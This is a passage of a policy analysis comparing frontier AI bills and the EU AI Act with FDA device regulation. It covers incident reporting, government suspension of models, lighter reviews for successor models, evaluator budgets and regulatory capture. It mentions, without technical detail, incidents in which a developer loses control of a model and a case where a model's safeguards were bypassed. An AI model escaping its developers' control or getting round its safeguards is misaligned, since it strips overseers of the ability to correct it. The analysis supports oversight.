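| FRONTIER | Public report; no approval | Yearly audits; verifier's reports | Developer; 72 hours to report | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days | New report if new or "substantially" modified | Fines; general state law survives |
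| MONITOR | Approval, after independent checks | – | – | Government can block models | – | – |
| SAFE AI draft | Government tests against federal standards | Incident reports; human oversight | Developer, with government evaluators on site | Government can block or halt models | Possible limits on growth in capabilities | Developers liable for models' unintended actions |
| SB 53 | Public report; no approval | Safety framework; risk summaries | Developer; 15 days to report | Fines only | New report if new or "substantially" modified | Fines |
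| EU AI Act | Developer's own tests; no approval | Risk reduction; incident reports | Developer; Commission can demand data | Commission can restrict or recall models | Lighter checks for some similar models | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |

Several of these regimes share a weakness with device reporting, which is that the company decides first whether an incident counts. The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, developers must report loss of control of a model only if it caused death or injury, so near misses can go unreported, as they could under the SANDBOX Act.

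FRONTIER's July text drops that condition, so a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was harmed. The public could also report incidents, but the department would be required to read only the developers' reports. Evaluators inside the company, like those in the SAFE AI draft, could see problems that the company would prefer not to classify as incidents.

FRONTIER's requirements for studying a model after release are much vaguer than its reporting rules. The verifier must assess how well the developer monitors risks, but its report doesn't have to compare the results of tests before release with what happened in use. Adding this comparison would take little extra work and would help the department judge how far to trust the tests on the developer's next model.

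The same bill treats withdrawal more carefully. The FDA had to prove its case before Makena came off the market, which took years. FRONTIER would let the secretary suspend a model first and justify the decision afterwards, but the suspension would expire unless the secretary made new findings, so a mistaken order would not last long by default. Fable 5 was unavailable for about a month, so a 45-day provisional order could have covered the whole period. But officials would first have had to explain in writing how bypassing the model's safeguards could lead to a catastrophe, and they might not have been able to, because Anthropic had described the flaw as narrow.

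Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, so none seems likely to recreate the liability shield that premarket approval gives device makers. A September draft from Senate negotiators would have overridden such laws, while also creating a duty of care for AI firms (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The SAFE AI draft is the only one of the three that clearly adds to developers' liability. How much this helps victims will depend on the details. When OpenAI proposed its own scheme in June, the Institute for Security and Technology called liability the hardest part to define, because OpenAI had stated it as a single principle without a workable standard.

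### Would a similar model get a lighter review?

A developer whose model has just passed a full review will want to know why a slightly better version needs another full review. The 510(k) pathway is based on the same reasoning, and at the current pace of model releases, regulators would hear this argument every few months.

FRONTIER's July text contains no formal shortcut, but its wording could allow one. A developer must publish a new report if a model is new or has had a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as publishing the weights or adding a feature. The definition doesn't mention retraining. A retrained version such as Fable 5.1 would presumably count as new, but the bill doesn't define "new".

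The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. The developer would apply them first, as device makers do after clearance, using a process set out in its own safety framework.

Europe already has something closer to 510(k). The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on quick tests of dangerous capabilities. This is stricter than 510(k) in one respect, because the comparison covers danger as well as similarity. But quick tests could miss a new kind of danger. Many successors may also fail to qualify, because models usually become more capable from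 one version to the next.

Small differences between models could also add up quickly. The surgical meshes that Zargar and Carr traced typically had an ancestry of seven generations, and a frontier developer would take about a year and a half to release that many generations of models.

Lighter reviews could still be reasonable under two conditions. First, testers should compare each version with the last model that had a full review, rather than the previous version, so that small changes can't accumulate unnoticed. Second, if someone finds a serious fault in that reference model, the regulator should reopen the reviews of every model that relied on it. Nobody seems to have done this systematically for the meshes that descended from ProteGen. Reopening reviews would be much easier for hosted models, which testers can recheck quickly.

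### Staff and budgets

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for the US government. Its appropriation is $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). FRONTIER's sponsors took the core of their bill from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). That draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay experts more than the normal government scale.

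By a rough calculation, that money would have to cover CAISI's reviews of about 24 models a year. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about five frontier labs, and the calculation assumes each releases a new version every 76 days.

| | Current budget | Budget proposed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $15 million | $100 million |
| Funding per model, if CAISI did nothing else | About $625,000 | About $4.2 million |

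Twenty-four reviews a year is fewer than the 31 new devices a year that the FDA approved through PMA. With 30 days for each review, CAISI would have about two under way at any time. That looks manageable, though the true workload could be quite different. It would be harder to hire people who can test a model as skilfully as the developer's own staff, at a fraction of the pay.

Evaluators inside companies would cost more. Placing ten in each of five labs, at $300,000 a year per evaluator including overheads, would cost the government $15 million a year, which is CAISI's whole appropriation. FRONTIER avoids much of this cost by making the largest developers hire verifiers. The institute thinks that with so few labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

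A staff shortage is most harmful when a missed deadline counts as permission. OpenAI's June proposal would have let a developer release its model if CAISI didn't finish in time, so the institute concluded that the check would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The SANDBOX Act has a similar rule for agencies that fail to answer a waiver request. If a late review instead kept the model off the market, as at the FDA, developers would have a reason to support a bigger review budget.

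### Capture by large firms

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The fear is that leading companies will help write rules that only they can afford to follow. Device makers with experienced legal departments have a similar advantage over small firms.

The bills' size limits partly address this. Under FRONTIER's July text, a start-up would not need a verifier until it had spent $10 billion on AI development in three years and taken in more than $5 billion. Any developer that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to publish reports, but these would cost little compared with the training.

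Companies can also capture regulation by making it weak. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company was on the defensive. Amodei asked for more in his November plan, so public criticism may be able to counteract lobbying, at least when a draft leaks.

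The verifiers could be captured too. FRONTIER requires them to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but each developer would choose its own verifier, and a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this by revoking a verifier's licence if models it has approved turn out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. As a further safeguard, the Commerce Department could charge developers a fee and assign the verifiers itself. Australia funds its joint replacement registry through a similar fee.

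### Delay and foreign competition

A 30-day review would take up about 40% of the typical 76 days between versions. It would delay users by less than that suggests, because developers could run some of their own final checks during the review. GPT-5.6's partners could also use the model during its 12-day wait. Any partners who defend computer systems can use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the model. Somebody has to choose the partners, which is another reason to publish the rules.

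Obernolte wants FRONTIER to keep the United States "the global leader in AI", and many opponents of regulation worry that reviews would let China catch up. The Center for American Progress says the leading American labs are clearly ahead, though Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are also developing frontier models.

How a review affects that lead depends on what the developer must stop doing while it waits. If the review only postpones release, the developer can keep working on the next model. With ten successive 30-day reviews, the tenth model would then be released 30 days late, not 300.

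Amodei's proposed wait could add up, because it would delay the use of a strong model to build its successor. Suppose three of the next ten models are much stronger than their predecessors, and the developer waits 75 days after each. If work on the successor stopped each time, the total delay would be 225 days. The delay would probably be much shorter, since the developer could keep working with older models, but a lead of a few months could still shrink noticeably.

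Some of the rules would help protect the lead. A competitor gains far more from stealing a model's weights than from a 30-day delay, and FRONTIER would require large developers to explain how they secure their weights and to report any theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The bill also counts foreign companies that do business in the United States as developers, but it would do little about a foreign model whose weights anyone can download. American developers could therefore face a review that some of their competitors escape.
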